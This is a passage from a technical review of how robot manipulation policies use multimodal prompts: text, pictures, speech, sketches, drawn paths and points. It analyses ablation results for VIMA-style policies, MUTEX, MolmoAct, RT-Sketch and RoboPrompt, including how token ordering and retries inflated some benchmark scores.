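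Masking the pictures changed the average success rate of the policy with image patches and cross-attention from 63.9% to 64.8%, which is within sampling error. One reason is that even with the picture, this policy succeeded at rearranging a scene only 12.5% of the time, so masking the picture could not lower success on that task by much.

### How a policy can succeed without a prompt

Parekh and colleagues compare the no-prompt results with a random-chance rate of 0.125% per action, or one in 800, where 800 is the sum of the options for an action's 14 coordinates. The chance of guessing 14 independent coordinates would be far smaller, because the options multiply. Neither number is a useful baseline, because a trained policy reaches for objects rather than random points. A fairer comparison is a policy that picks up any object on the table and puts it in the container.

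That simple strategy would do well on this benchmark. The standard pick-and-place scene has only one distractor, and certain shapes always serve as containers, so a guess would be right about half the time. A wrong guess also does little harm, because a run continues until the robot succeeds or has taken ten actions. In one run with random letters as text, the policy put all the objects into the container, and the run counted as a success. Some training demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes, so the policies had examples of trying again.

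A policy can identify the sweeping task from the tool alone, because sweeping was the only training task that used a spatula. The cross-attention policy with object tokens swept successfully in 97.5% of runs both with the full prompt and with no prompt. This supports the suspicion that VIMA's high score on sweeping is little evidence of whether it uses the constraint in the prompt.

Parekh and colleagues then ran a test that allowed no mistakes, and another that also added distractors resembling the target in shape or texture. Each cell shows success with the full prompt, then with no prompt.

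| Policy | Retries allowed | No mistakes | No mistakes, more distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, object tokens | 82.7 / 52.4 | 70.3 / 45.2 | 53.8 / 33.0 |
| Cross-attention, patches | 63.9 / 26.5 | 58.2 / 19.5 | 27.9 / 6.7 |
| Concatenation, object tokens | 80.4 / 30.9 | 72.2 / 7.0 | 60.2 / 5.9 |
| Concatenation, patches | 67.1 / 30.4 | 61.2 / 22.5 | 29.2 / 6.5 |

Without retries, the no-prompt success rate for concatenation with object tokens fell from 30.9% to 7.0%, so retries explain most of that success. They don't explain the 45.2% for cross-attention with object tokens. With no prompt, that policy chose correctly on its first attempt in 99% of pick-and-place runs. With six distractors, it still succeeded 69% of the time, compared with about 14% for a random guess among seven objects. It did no better with the full prompt, at 65.5%.

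The likely cause is the order of the object tokens. In every observation, the container's token came first and the target's second, followed by the distractors'. A policy could therefore learn to put the second object into the first, regardless of the prompt.

When Parekh and colleagues shuffled the tokens but left the prompt intact, success fell from 82.7% to 40.9%. With no mistakes allowed, it fell from 70.3% to 24.9%. First-attempt success at pick-and-place fell from 99% to 22.5%, even though the prompt still showed both objects.

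The policy had also not been trained on shuffled tokens, which could explain part of the drop, so the team trained new versions on them. With retries, the cross-attention policy reached 59.7% and the concatenation policy 70.6%. On new combinations of shapes and textures, the cross-attention policy reached 42.1%, compared with 81.8% for the version trained and tested on ordered tokens. These lower scores are probably a better estimate of how well the policies match prompts to objects. Shuffling the tokens in runs without a prompt would have tested the leak more directly, but the team did not do this.

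The original VIMA may have had less of this problem because it used a detector, which doesn't necessarily list the objects in the same order, while Parekh and colleagues took perfect object outlines from the simulator. Li and colleagues also used the simulator's outlines, so token order may have raised some of their scores. Their 100% on "twist" is less likely to be inflated, since the order of the objects doesn't reveal an angle.

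Retries may have hidden the pictures' effect on the image-patch policy too in the masking test. With cross-attention, this policy completed pick-and-place at the first attempt in 88.5% of runs with the full prompt and 52% with no prompt. The words don't specify which object to move, so the pictures may have improved the first choice. Parekh and colleagues did not mask the pictures alone in a test without retries.

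### Half a prompt and no prompt

The policy with cross-attention and object tokens scored 36.3% with only the pictures and 52.4% with an empty prompt. In pick-and-place, it succeeded in 74.5% of runs with only the pictures and 99.5% with an empty prompt. This is odd because the pictures were correct, and adding them would not lower the average score of a system that combined messages by the probability formula.

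Parekh and colleagues suggest a reason why nonsense text did less damage than no text. They write that all the training prompts begin with words, so a policy may struggle with a sequence that begins with a picture. Nonsense text keeps something word-like at the start. The same idea could explain why an empty prompt does less harm than pictures alone.

This hypothesis has two problems. One of the benchmark's templates, "{object} is kobar than {object}", begins with a picture, yet masking its text still lowered success from 100% to 76%, about as much as in pick-and-place. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why only one of the four designs did clearly worse with half a prompt than with none. Both patch policies scored about the same in the two conditions, and concatenation with object tokens did better with only the pictures than with no prompt (39.0% compared with 30.9%).

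The 52.4% may be the unusual result, since the policy's 36.3% with pictures alone is in line with the other designs. Cross-attention keeps the robot's history in its own sequence, which stays intact when the prompt is removed. The controller might then still use the order of the object tokens, while an unfamiliar picture-only prompt might interfere. With concatenation, removing the prompt changes the single sequence that the controller works from. No experiment has isolated this effect in the four policies.

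### Accepting a modality and using it

These results suggest a different explanation for the small effect Jiang and colleagues found when they altered the words in VIMA's prompts. Success with objects in new positions fell from 81.5% to 80.8% when they masked random words, and to 78.2% when they swapped words. They attributed this robustness to T5, but also noted that a swap could change the meaning of the task. A policy that followed the changed meaning would fail the original task, so a small drop may only mean that the policy made little use of the words.

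A policy that accepts pictures in its prompts may ignore them. The minimum test is to mask each part of the prompt separately and report the results by task, because an average can hide that a policy relies heavily on a picture in some tasks and ignores it in others. The tests also need scenes in which the missing part matters. If the container is obvious and there are only two objects to choose from, a policy can succeed without the picture, especially if it can try again.

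A drop in success is not conclusive either, since the policy is also unfamiliar with incomplete prompts. Training a second policy that never receives the removed modality, then comparing the two, avoids this problem. *LangForce* (2026) did this for text, with a VLA tested on 24 simulated household tasks. The version trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the version trained with them 47.8%, so the instructions added about three points.

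### Tests on larger policies

Parekh and colleagues chose to test only policies of about VIMA's size, and only in simulation with templated prompts. Their percentages may not apply to the much larger VLAs that came later. Researchers have since repeated the empty-prompt test on several of these, mostly with text-only prompts.

How well a policy performs without a prompt depends on how much the scene reveals about the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on two groups of LIBERO tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, all the tasks share the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the goal. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. In LIBERO-Object, where the scene differs between tasks, it fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. The policy in *Let It Be Simple* (2026) showed a sharper contrast: without a prompt, it scored 8.8% on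 LIBERO-Goal and 97.2% on LIBERO-Object.

A policy can encode an instruction without acting on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's category from the policies' internal activity more than 99% of the time, but the policies used that information mainly when the scene alone didn't determine the task.

Nonsense text can also have little effect on a VLA. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a robot given "fdsgfdsgsd" still reached for the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements as with the original instruction. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that the VLAs π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one that named an object missing from the scene. A policy can therefore respond to whether an instruction is present without checking whether the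 object it names is there.

Larger models are also sensitive to wording. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rephrase LIBERO instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 91.5% to 78.5% for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and from 77.5% to 58.2% for OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA. These drops are larger than those in the VIMA-style policies, but the crowdworkers' wording also varied more than Parekh and colleagues' templates.

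For pictures, the closest later tests involve marks on the camera image. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) studied requests such as "my cup", which a general policy can't interpret. Its system highlighted the user's cup in the image and rewrote the instruction to match the highlight. The paper also tested the system with each part removed in turn. The highlight alone was unreliable while the instruction still referred to "my cup", and the rewritten instruction alone gave only limited gains. Here both parts contributed, and the policy needed words that matched the mark.

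*MaskWAM* (2026) found that training can determine whether a policy uses such a mark. In real-robot tasks with ambiguous instructions, its prompts included a mask showing the target object's area in the image. A policy that only received the mask as input succeeded 21.6% of the time. A policy that received the same mask but was also trained to predict the object's mask in future frames succeeded 84.9% of the time.

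## MUTEX: one policy for text, speech, images and video

The VIMA-style policies had trained only on complete prompts, which may be one reason they did badly when part of a prompt was missing. In *MUTEX*, Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu (2023) trained a policy that accepts six kinds of task description, alone or together. Given a single description, it did better on average than policies trained only on that kind. Giving it several descriptions at once did not help.

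### Six descriptions of one task

MUTEX's six kinds of prompt cover text, speech and pictures, each in a brief and a detailed form. A text goal states the result, such as "put the bread on the white plate". Text instructions break the task into steps, such as moving the gripper to the bread, holding it and lifting it. Speech goals and speech instructions give the same information in a synthetic voice. The visual prompts are a goal image and a video of the whole task.

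A frozen, pretrained CLIP, a model of images and text, first encodes the written and visual descriptions, and Whisper, a speech recogniser that is also pretrained and frozen, encodes the spoken ones. Small trainable networks called projection layers then turn each description into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, so a 16-frame video ends up the same size as a sentence. As in VIMA, cross-attention supplies the robot's observations with information from the prompt, so adding or removing a description changes only the number of embeddings available.

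### Two training stages

In both stages, the policy learns to reproduce demonstrated actions. At each step of the first stage, the training program picks one or more of the six descriptions at random and hides the others. This is modality dropout, which OmniVLA, a later navigation policy, also uses. If the program picks more than one description, it also hides part of each, such as a word or two of the text or a few frames of the video. The policy must then predict the hidden parts as well as the robot's actions. It can use the goal image to fill the gap in "put the … on the white plate", and the sentence to reconstruct a hidden part of the image.

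Shah and colleagues considered video the most informative of the six, so the second stage pulls the other embeddings towards the video's. If f_V is the embedding of the video and f_m is the embedding of another description of the same task, the second stage adds the loss

L_match = Σ_m ‖f_m − f_V‖²,

where m runs over the other five kinds of description. This is an L2 loss, meaning that it grows with the squared distance between the embeddings. Only the projection layers for those five kinds change in this stage. The video embedding and the rest of the policy stay fixed.

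When one sentence goes with several different videos, the embedding that minimises a squared-distance loss is the average of the videos' embeddings. Averaging keeps what the videos have in common, while details that vary between them, such as where the bread lay, tend to cancel out. Matching can therefore bring a sentence closer to what videos of a familiar task usually show, but it can't supply the details of any particular video.

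### Gains from joint training

The simulated tests used 100 tasks from LIBERO, with 50 demonstrations of each. For the real robot, the team collected 30 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks, which involved 17 objects. Every task had 11 descriptions of each kind, eight for training and three for testing. The tests used new descriptions and object positions, but the same tasks as in training. In simulation, the team trained the policy three times, each with a different random seed, and ran each task 20 times after each training run. On the real robot, they tested five of the 50 tasks, with ten runs per task for each kind of description.

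For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained a separate policy for each kind of description. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Description | Simulation, separate policies | Simulation, MUTEX | Real robot, separate policies | Real robot, MUTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text goal | 41.7 | 50.1 | 52 | 64 |
| Text instructions | 39.9 | 53.0 | 48 | 58 |
| Goal image | 58.7 | 61.6 | 42 | 62 |
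| Video | 62.0 | 63.2 | 52 | 64 |
| Speech goal | 22.3 | 40.9 | 32 | 50 |
| Speech instructions | 28.4 | 46.0 | 46 | 60 |

On average, joint training raised success by 10.3 points in simulation and 14.3 points on the real robot. In simulation, nearly all the gain came from text and speech. The gains for goal images and video were 2.9 and 1.2 points, well within the spread of about six points across seeds.

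The separate policies may have been stronger than their scores in the table. To choose a model size for them, the team trained three sizes with one seed each. Their best scores averaged 48.2%, compared with 42.2% for the separate policies in the table and 52.5% for MUTEX. Picking the best of three runs favours lucky ones, so 48.2% is probably too high. But the speech-goal policy fell from 34% in that comparison to 22.3% in the table, a large drop for a result with a reported spread of only 1.2 points.

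On the real robot, much of the gain seems to come from fewer misunderstandings. Shah and colleagues counted the runs in which the robot completed a sensible task other than the one the user had asked for, such as moving the wrong object. These made up 35.4% of runs with the separate policies (85 of 240) and 16.7% with MUTEX (40 of 240). They don't explain why the count covers only 240 of the 300 runs per method. Across all 300, failures fell by 43, from 164 to 121, so better identification of the task could account for the whole improvement.

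Training on all six kinds of description without the masked-prediction stage gave an average success rate of 36.2% in simulation, lower than for the separate policies. Running both stages at the same time gave 41.2%. Masked prediction without matching gave 48.3%, and adding matching as a second stage raised this to 52.5%. Success with text instructions rose most from adding matching, from 39.4% to 53.0%.

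The method also needs all six descriptions for every training task, and these take a lot of work to collect. *Robo-MUTUAL* reduced this need by pretraining an encoder to align the modalities using data from other domains, then training the robot on instructions in a single modality.

### Several descriptions at once

Shah and colleagues also tested combined prompts in simulation:

| Prompt | Success with the combination (%) | Success with each part alone (%) |
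|---|---|---|
| Text goal and speech goal | 50.1 | 50.1 and 40.9 |
| Text goal and goal image | 59.2 | 50.1 and 61.6 |
| Speech instructions and video | 59.6 | 46.0 and 63.2 |
| All six | 60.1 | 40.9 to 63.2 |

No combination scored higher than the best single description in it, and all six descriptions together scored lower than the video alone. Shah and colleagues suggest that MUTEX had already learned everything that each modality could contribute to the others, so adding a second description did not help. They think the score with all six may have been lower because so many descriptions are hard to interpret together.

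That 3.1-point drop may only be noise, since the video result varied by about six points across seeds. The paper doesn't report how much the results for the combinations varied, nor does it compare results seed by seed, which might be more precise. The results show no benefit from combining descriptions, but they aren't enough to conclude that it hurt performance.

The results only partly support the suggestion that MUTEX had already learned everything. Text goals had a success rate of 50.1% and video goals 63.2%, so the text embedding had not absorbed all the useful information in a video. Adding a goal image to the text goal raised success by nine points. The image evidently gave the policy information that the text had not, although the image alone worked at least as well as the two together.

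A simpler explanation is that the tasks left little ambiguity to remove. Every test task was one of the 100 from training, and the team had filtered out wording that could refer to the wrong object, so any one description, read correctly, was enough to identify the task. In the probability formula, the posterior is then concentrated on one goal, and a second message rules out nothing more. A second message can still help when the policy misinterprets the first, which may be why the goal image improved on the text goal. Some of the remaining failures were probably movement errors, which a better description would not prevent.

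An uninformative description can even slightly lower a policy's success. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compared policies trained with and without instructions. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark in which each scene identifies its task, removing the instructions raised success by about 2.7 points.

MUTEX's training may also have disadvantaged combined prompts. In the first stage, whenever the policy received several descriptions, parts of them were missing. It received complete combinations only in the second stage, when most of its layers no longer changed.

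### New tasks from a demonstration and a sentence

Combining descriptions did help in an earlier experiment with less familiar tasks. In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) gave a simulated robot tasks absent from its training, each specified by one demonstration and one sentence.

The robot had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. The sentence identified the object by name, colour or shape and the container by colour or position, which gave 300 possible tasks. If the demonstration shows a cup going into a red container at the front left, and the containers are in different places when the robot does the task, the user might mean the red one, the front one or the left one. The sentence specifies which. If the sentence describes the object in words that the policy has never encountered, the demonstration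 shows which object they refer to.

Yu and Mooney's system, DeL-TaCo, encodes the first and last frames of the demonstration with a small vision network and the sentence with a frozen language model. In the main test, they trained it on 198 tasks and tested it on the other 102, which involved new objects, colours and shapes. A second test used 54 tasks with new colours and shapes but familiar objects.

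| Prompt | New objects, colours and shapes (%) | New colours and shapes only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 17.1 | 25.4 |
| Demonstration | 20.8 | 20.0 |
| Both | 25.8 | 31.6 |

The combination beat the better single prompt by 5.0 and 6.2 points. These gains are modest, since the spread across seeds was two to three points in the main test and four to six in the second. All the success rates are low. A robot that handled objects perfectly but guessed which object and container to use would succeed about 17% of the time. The reported figures are also slightly inflated, because each averages the ten best of 80 to 90 test rounds during training.

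Even so, the demonstration-only policy needed further training on about 50 demonstrations of each new task, or some 5,000 in total, to match the policy that received both a demonstration and a sentence.

In the main test, the sentence fully specified the task for anyone who understood the words. The demonstration helped because the policy did not know some of them, not because it narrowed what the user could have meant. Yu and Mooney also ran a test in which the sentence was ambiguous. The scene contained two identical objects, and only the demonstration showed which one to take, while only the sentence made the container clear. The probability formula predicts a large gain from combining such complementary messages. But success rose only from 27.5% with the demonstration alone to 30.5% with both, a gain within the spread across seeds, so the policy apparently made little use of how the messages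 complemented each other.

Yu and Mooney's experiments are also relevant to MUTEX's matching loss. They argued that pulling a demonstration's embedding directly towards the sentence's makes the two nearly identical, so giving the policy both adds little. They instead used a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so each embedding can keep information the other lacks. With this loss the combined prompt scored 25.8%, compared with 12.5% when the loss pulled the embeddings directly together.

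This gives some support to the idea that matching made MUTEX's descriptions redundant. However, Yu and Mooney's policy did even worse, at 10.0%, when no loss linked the embeddings, so making the embeddings similar was not the main problem. Giving combined prompts to the version of MUTEX that skipped the matching stage would test the idea directly, but Shah and colleagues did not report doing this.

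*Masked IRL* (2025) applies the same combination to a harder problem, in which a robot arm works out what a person cares about from a demonstration and an instruction such as "Stay away". The instruction doesn't identify what to avoid, and the demonstrated path could reflect several preferences. Together they can show that the person wants the arm to stay away from a laptop. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language, so the saving comes from a better way of combining the two and doesn't measure the value of adding an instruction.

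*Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on 10,000 hours of real robot recordings. Given a sentence and one demonstration, it succeeded 57.5% of the time on six real-world tasks it had not trained on. To measure what the demonstration contributed, the paper compared a version of the policy trained on only 400 hours of recordings with one trained on the same data without demonstrations in its prompts. Across 12 tasks, the version with demonstrations succeeded 24.2% of the time and the one without succeeded 9.0% of the time. Most of that gap came from six tasks that required new skills, for which the policies received some extra training. On the other six, the scores were 13.3% and 8.5%. The comparison shows that adding a demonstration to a sentence can help a lot, but it does not measure how much the sentence contributes.

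### Benefits in training and benefits in prompting

A policy may benefit from training on several modalities, from receiving several in one prompt, or from both. Let S(T, P) be the success rate of a policy trained on the kinds of description in T and prompted with those in P. For text and images, the two benefits are

training benefit for text = S(text and image, text) − S(text, text)

prompting benefit = S(text and image, text and image) − max[S(text and image, text), S(text and image, image)].

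The second formula subtracts the better of the two single prompts, because a user who could provide only one would do best to choose that one.

MUTEX trained on all six kinds. Its training benefit for text goals is 8.4 points, and the prompting benefit of a text goal with a goal image is −2.4 points. MUTEX with the combined prompt scores 17.5 points higher than the text-only policy, but this difference is not strong evidence for multimodal prompts, because 8.4 of those points come from training and the rest come from adding an image that worked at least as well by itself.

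Yu and Mooney's five-point gain more closely reflects the benefit of adding sentences to the prompt, because their demonstration-only policy also used sentences in training, through the contrastive loss, but never received them in its prompt.

Training on several kinds of prompt can also reduce performance. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy to accept a sentence, a click on an object in the camera image, or both, and compared it with a policy trained only on sentences, using a real robot arm. Both policies started from π0, and a separate model turned each click into an outline of the object. When the prompt included a click, the sentence was something like "pick up this block". The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 12 to 24 runs.

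| Test | Language-only policy, sentence | Joint policy, sentence | Joint policy, sentence and click | Joint policy, click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block, familiar wording | 70.8 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Putting a block in a bowl, familiar wording | 80.0 | 40.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Picking up a block, new terms | 18.8 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 93.8 |
| Putting a block in a bowl, new terms | 30.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
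| Sorting toys from new categories | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 100 |

With familiar wording, joint training lowered success on sentences by about 40 points, and the joint policy still did worse than the language-only one when a click was added. Yanagida and colleagues suggest that the joint policy may have had too few language-only examples in its second stage of training. In their simulations, omitting those examples from that stage lowered success on sentences by 22 to 28 points.

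With new terms or new kinds of toy, the click made a large difference. Adding a sentence to the click did not help consistently. Compared with the click alone, the combined prompt succeeded in one more run out of 20 in one test, four fewer out of 16 in another, and the same number in the third. Much as with MUTEX, the combination did about as well as its more useful part, probably for a similar reason: the click identified the object, and the scene made the action fairly obvious.

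Removing a modality from a pretrained policy can be misleading too. *GIFT* (2026) improved the performance of CogACT, a VLA that takes language instructions, by adding goal images. With goal images alone, further training became unstable and success fell to 0% on both a grasping and a stacking task. The pretrained policy had always worked from a sentence and probably depended on having one. Missing information is unlikely to explain a complete failure, since a goal image of a finished stack shows much of what the user wants.

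## Sketches and drawn marks alongside an instruction

Drawing usually takes less effort than making a goal image or a demonstration video. A user can sketch the finished scene, as in *RT-Sketch*, or mark the robot's camera image with a path or a point. The *RT-Sketch* policy takes a sketch instead of an instruction. Several later systems combine a mark with an instruction, much as Bolt's program combined pointing with speech.

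### A sketch in place of an instruction

Sundaresan and colleagues built their policy by removing the part of RT-1 that encoded the instruction and adding the goal sketch as an extra image alongside the recent camera images. The policy has no input for words. They also assumed that a sketch would contain no written notes, so a user can't supply words by writing "upright" next to a can.

The network that drew goal sketches for the 80,000 demonstrations first had to learn from people's drawings. One person drew 500 randomly chosen final camera frames in black outline, leaving out the robot's arm. The team used these drawings to fine-tune the network, which had already learned from 1,000 internet pictures, each with five outline drawings by crowdworkers. In this kind of network, a generator produces drawings while a discriminator tries to tell them from human ones. For an image o with n human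 drawings g₁ to gₙ, the loss was

(λ/n) Σₖ L_GAN(o, gₖ) + minₖ L₁(o, gₖ).

The first term rewards drawings that pass for human-made, and λ sets its weight. The second measures the pixel-by-pixel difference from the closest human drawing. People sketch the same scene in different ways, and comparing against only the closest drawing avoids penalizing the network for matching one person's version and not another's.

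During policy training, the program chose at random among the network's line drawing of the final frame, a coloured version, an edge-detected image and the original photograph, so that the policy would accept drawings with different amounts of detail.

The table shows how far, in pixels, objects ended up from their intended place. Each row covers 15 scenarios on a real robot, and most of the figures vary by one to three pixels.

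| Test | Instruction (RT-1) | Goal sketch | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 |
| Knock a can over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Stand a can upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.03 | 4.45 | not tested |
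| Irrelevant objects in the scene | not tested | 4.78 | 7.95 |

The row for standing a can upright shows most clearly what each prompt lacks. Unlike the sketch policy, RT-1 stood the cans up, but in the wrong place. An instruction to place a can upright doesn't mention a location, so RT-1's 7.84 pixels is the distance from a target it was never given. The pixel score also ignores orientation, so only the human raters, who watched videos of the runs, registered that the sketch policy had failed at the task.

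When given ambiguous instructions such as "complete the rainbow", RT-1 got stuck in repeated attempts in 40% of runs, compared with 13% for the sketch policy.

The robot's accuracy also depended on how people drew the sketches. Most of the results come from line drawings made over an image. When the person drew freehand on a blank canvas beside a reference picture, the error for moving one object near another rose from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels, which is worse than RT-1's error with words. That figure comes from only five runs, and freehand drawing made little difference for opening a drawer (3.75 pixels compared with 3.34). Six other people's sketches worked about as well as the originals, but those people traced photographs of the finished scene. A real user could trace the objects that stay in place but would have to draw the moved object freehand.

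Sundaresan and colleagues left their proposal to combine sketches with language for future work and did not test it.

### A path drawn over the camera image

A trajectory sketch shows the movement instead of the result. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy that takes such a sketch along with an instruction. The policy is a VLA with about seven billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington.

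Given only an instruction, MolmoAct first predicts tokens that describe how far away each part of the scene is, then a path for the gripper, and then the movement itself. The path is up to five points on the camera image, joined by straight lines. A user can look at this path on a screen and draw a different one.

The program draws the user's path directly onto the camera image, so the path reaches the network through the same image encoder as the rest of the scene. The instruction enters as text, as usual. If I⁺ is the image with the path on it and T is the instruction, the policy chooses the tokens a₁, a₂, … of the next movement with probability

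P(a | I⁺, T) = Πₖ P(aₖ | I⁺, T, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).

In this mode MolmoAct skips the first two stages and goes straight from the marked image to a movement.

The policy had to learn what the line means, but the existing robot recordings had no lines. To add them, Lee and colleagues used Molmo, a vision-language model, to locate the gripper in every frame. On each frame, they then drew a line from the gripper's current position through its later ones. About 40% of the examples in the first stage of training had such a line. As with the goal sketches, the line shows what the robot went on to do, so it always matches the demonstration and normally matches the instruction too.

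A line may also be redundant if every recording of a task follows the same route, because the policy can then predict the route from the scene and the instruction without the line. Many of the pictures in the VIMA-style policies' prompts went unused for a similar reason. For their main steering test, Lee and colleagues recorded half of the demonstrations along unusual routes to the same object. In those recordings, only the line shows which way the robot will go. They believe this helped the policy connect lines with movements, but they did not train a version without the unusual routes for comparison.

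### Redirecting the robot to the other bowl

That test used a clean bowl and a dirty one. In training, each demonstration came with an instruction that specified which bowl to pick up. In the test, the user first gave an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl", and MolmoAct predicted a path towards one of the two. The user then tried to redirect it to the other bowl by drawing a new path or by giving an instruction that one of ten participants had written.

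Each run scored 0.5 for moving towards the correct bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. The drawn path averaged 0.75 over 15 runs, which Lee and colleagues call a 75% success rate, although the score includes partial credit. They report that the path beat the new instructions by 33%. If that means percentage points, the new instructions averaged about 0.42. π0-FAST, another VLA, scored a further 29% lower with new instructions.

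These averages combine choosing a bowl with picking it up. To average 0.75 with the drawn path, the robot must have moved towards the correct bowl in at least 12 of the 15 runs. An average of 0.42 is possible with anywhere from 7 to 12 such runs. The drawn path was therefore at least as good for selecting the bowl, but working out how much better it was, if at all, would require the scores for individual runs.

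The design of the comparison also gave the path an advantage. Participants had to avoid the wording used in training, so they wrote instructions such as "pick up the bowl without tissue" and "pick up the bowl further", while the drawn paths had the same format as the lines in the training images. The result shows that a familiar kind of mark worked better than unfamiliar wording, but not whether a path would beat "pick up the clean bowl", an instruction used in training.

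A path drawn on an image does not specify depth, because each point on the image corresponds to a line of points in space at different distances from the camera. Lee and colleagues describe drawn paths as unambiguous, but they report that the robot often followed the path correctly as the camera saw it while moving too far forwards or backwards. They suggest converting the path to three dimensions using the policy's depth predictions, which it skips when following a drawing. They also found that the policy could not follow drawn paths for more complicated tasks. A successor, *MolmoAct2* (2026), has since appeared.

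A path can also help when the model draws it instead of the user, because it shows how the robot is about to move. A user who sees the path heading for the wrong object can correct it before the robot touches anything. In one comparison of such paths, ten people wrote 87 instructions for 30 pictures from the internet, and several models drew a path for each instruction. In more than 1,000 votes, people preferred MolmoAct's paths to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and HAMSTER, a model trained specifically to draw robot paths.

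### Points and gestures

A point carries less information than a path. It can indicate an object or a location, but the policy has to get the action from the words. *MolmoB0T* (Ai2, 2026) trained robot policies on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and gave some of the policies optional points to reduce the ambiguity of language.

The two policy designs receive the points in different ways. The main policy, a VLA called MolmoBot, takes the first camera frame of the run as an extra image. The program adds the point's coordinates in that frame to the instruction, in a short tag that also contains the object's name. The coordinates still refer to the first frame when a mobile robot drives around and its camera view changes. The network has to match the coordinates in the text to a place in the picture, whereas MolmoAct receives an image that contains the mark.

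MolmoBot-SPOC, a much smaller policy with 108 million trainable parameters, receives the coordinates as separate tokens. It uses sine and cosine functions to convert each pair of coordinates into a list of numbers, which a small trained layer turns into a token to go alongside the image and instruction tokens. The policy can take two points for moving an object to a container, one for the object and one for the container, and a single point for other tasks.

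Only three of the policies used points, all of them on a mobile robot with two arms. In simulation, the version of MolmoBot trained on several tasks opened doors in 70.2% of runs and opened cabinets, drawers and similar objects in 25.2%. A version trained only on doors succeeded in 77.7% of door runs. MolmoBot-SPOC scored 58.8% on doors and 21.8% on the other objects. *MolmoB0T* has no matching results for these policies without the points, or with the points but no instruction, so we can't tell how much the points contributed. The paper's best-known result, 79.2% success at moving objects on real tabletops, came from a policy that received no points.

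The points may have added little for some of these tasks. In the door task, the robot starts near the door it has to open, and the instruction already specifies whether to push or pull. A point could matter more in front of a cabinet with four identical drawers. The wording also reduces the need for points, because the program described each object using only phrases that fitted it better than the other objects nearby, according to a model that compares text with images. Users are less careful, so a point might help them more than it did in these tests.

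Pointing can also guide a robot indirectly, through a generated video. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues presented one such system, *This&That*, in 2025. The user gives an instruction and gestures, a model generates a video of the task, and the robot uses the video as a plan. *Controllable Video Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that the system interprets users' intentions more accurately than language-only methods, but gives no separate figures for the gestures and the words.

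The survey also describes how a system can turn a generated video into robot actions. One earlier system, AVDC, does this by tracking how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame and combining that motion with an estimate of depth. In any such system, the user's gesture affects the predicted video before it affects the robot's actions. If the gesture and the instruction indicated different objects, someone who watched the video before the robot moved might see which one the model had chosen.

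### Corrections during a run

The marks discussed so far describe the goal before the robot acts. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a user add marks while the robot is working. The user can draw a path or a target point on the camera image, or give a rough direction in words.

In RoboPrompt, a separate VLA with 0.77 billion parameters turns the mark into a draft of the next few movements. The policy that normally controls the robot doesn't receive the mark. The VLA receives the camera image with the mark on it and a second image containing only the mark, to make the mark easier to distinguish from the surrounding scene. A rough direction goes into the text of the instruction instead.

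Zou and colleagues trained this smaller model on 500 recordings of the robot in free play. As with MolmoAct, the training marks came from the robot's next movement and showed its gripper's path, the end of that path, or the overall direction. They also shifted and resized the marks at random, because people draw imprecisely.

The main policy then revises the draft. Policies of the kind that RoboPrompt works with start from random noise and remove it in steps until a sequence of movements remains. RoboPrompt starts them from a mixture of the draft, a, and random noise, ε:

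z = (1 − γ) a + γ ε.

At γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 it does what the policy would have done without the user. The program sets γ low just after a correction and raises it with each new sequence of movements, so the robot follows the drawing closely at first and gradually returns to the policy's usual behavior.

In practice, even a little noise removal could pull the robot most of the way back to those habits. To make the transition smoother, Zou and colleagues run the policy's noise removal backwards from the draft. This gives the noise, ε_rev, from which the policy would have produced roughly the same draft. They then replace ε with

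√(1 − ρ²) ε_rev + ρ ε,

where ρ sets the share of fresh noise. A low ρ preserves more of the user's drawing, and a high one gives the policy more freedom. Like the powers in the *LEGS-POMDP* system, γ and ρ set how much a message counts. Neither depends on how accurately this particular user draws.

In the main test, the robot picked up bread and put it in a pot, the left toaster or the right toaster. The training data contained 46 demonstrations for each destination, all with the same text, so the instruction did not specify which one the user wanted. The table shows the average percentage of the task completed and the average number of corrections per steered run.

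| Policy | No marks | Steered to left toaster | Steered to right toaster | Steered to pot | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6 | 77.5 | 72.4 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| Diffusion Policy | 46.5 | 71.3 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| FastWAM | 46.2 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 52.3 | 3.0 |

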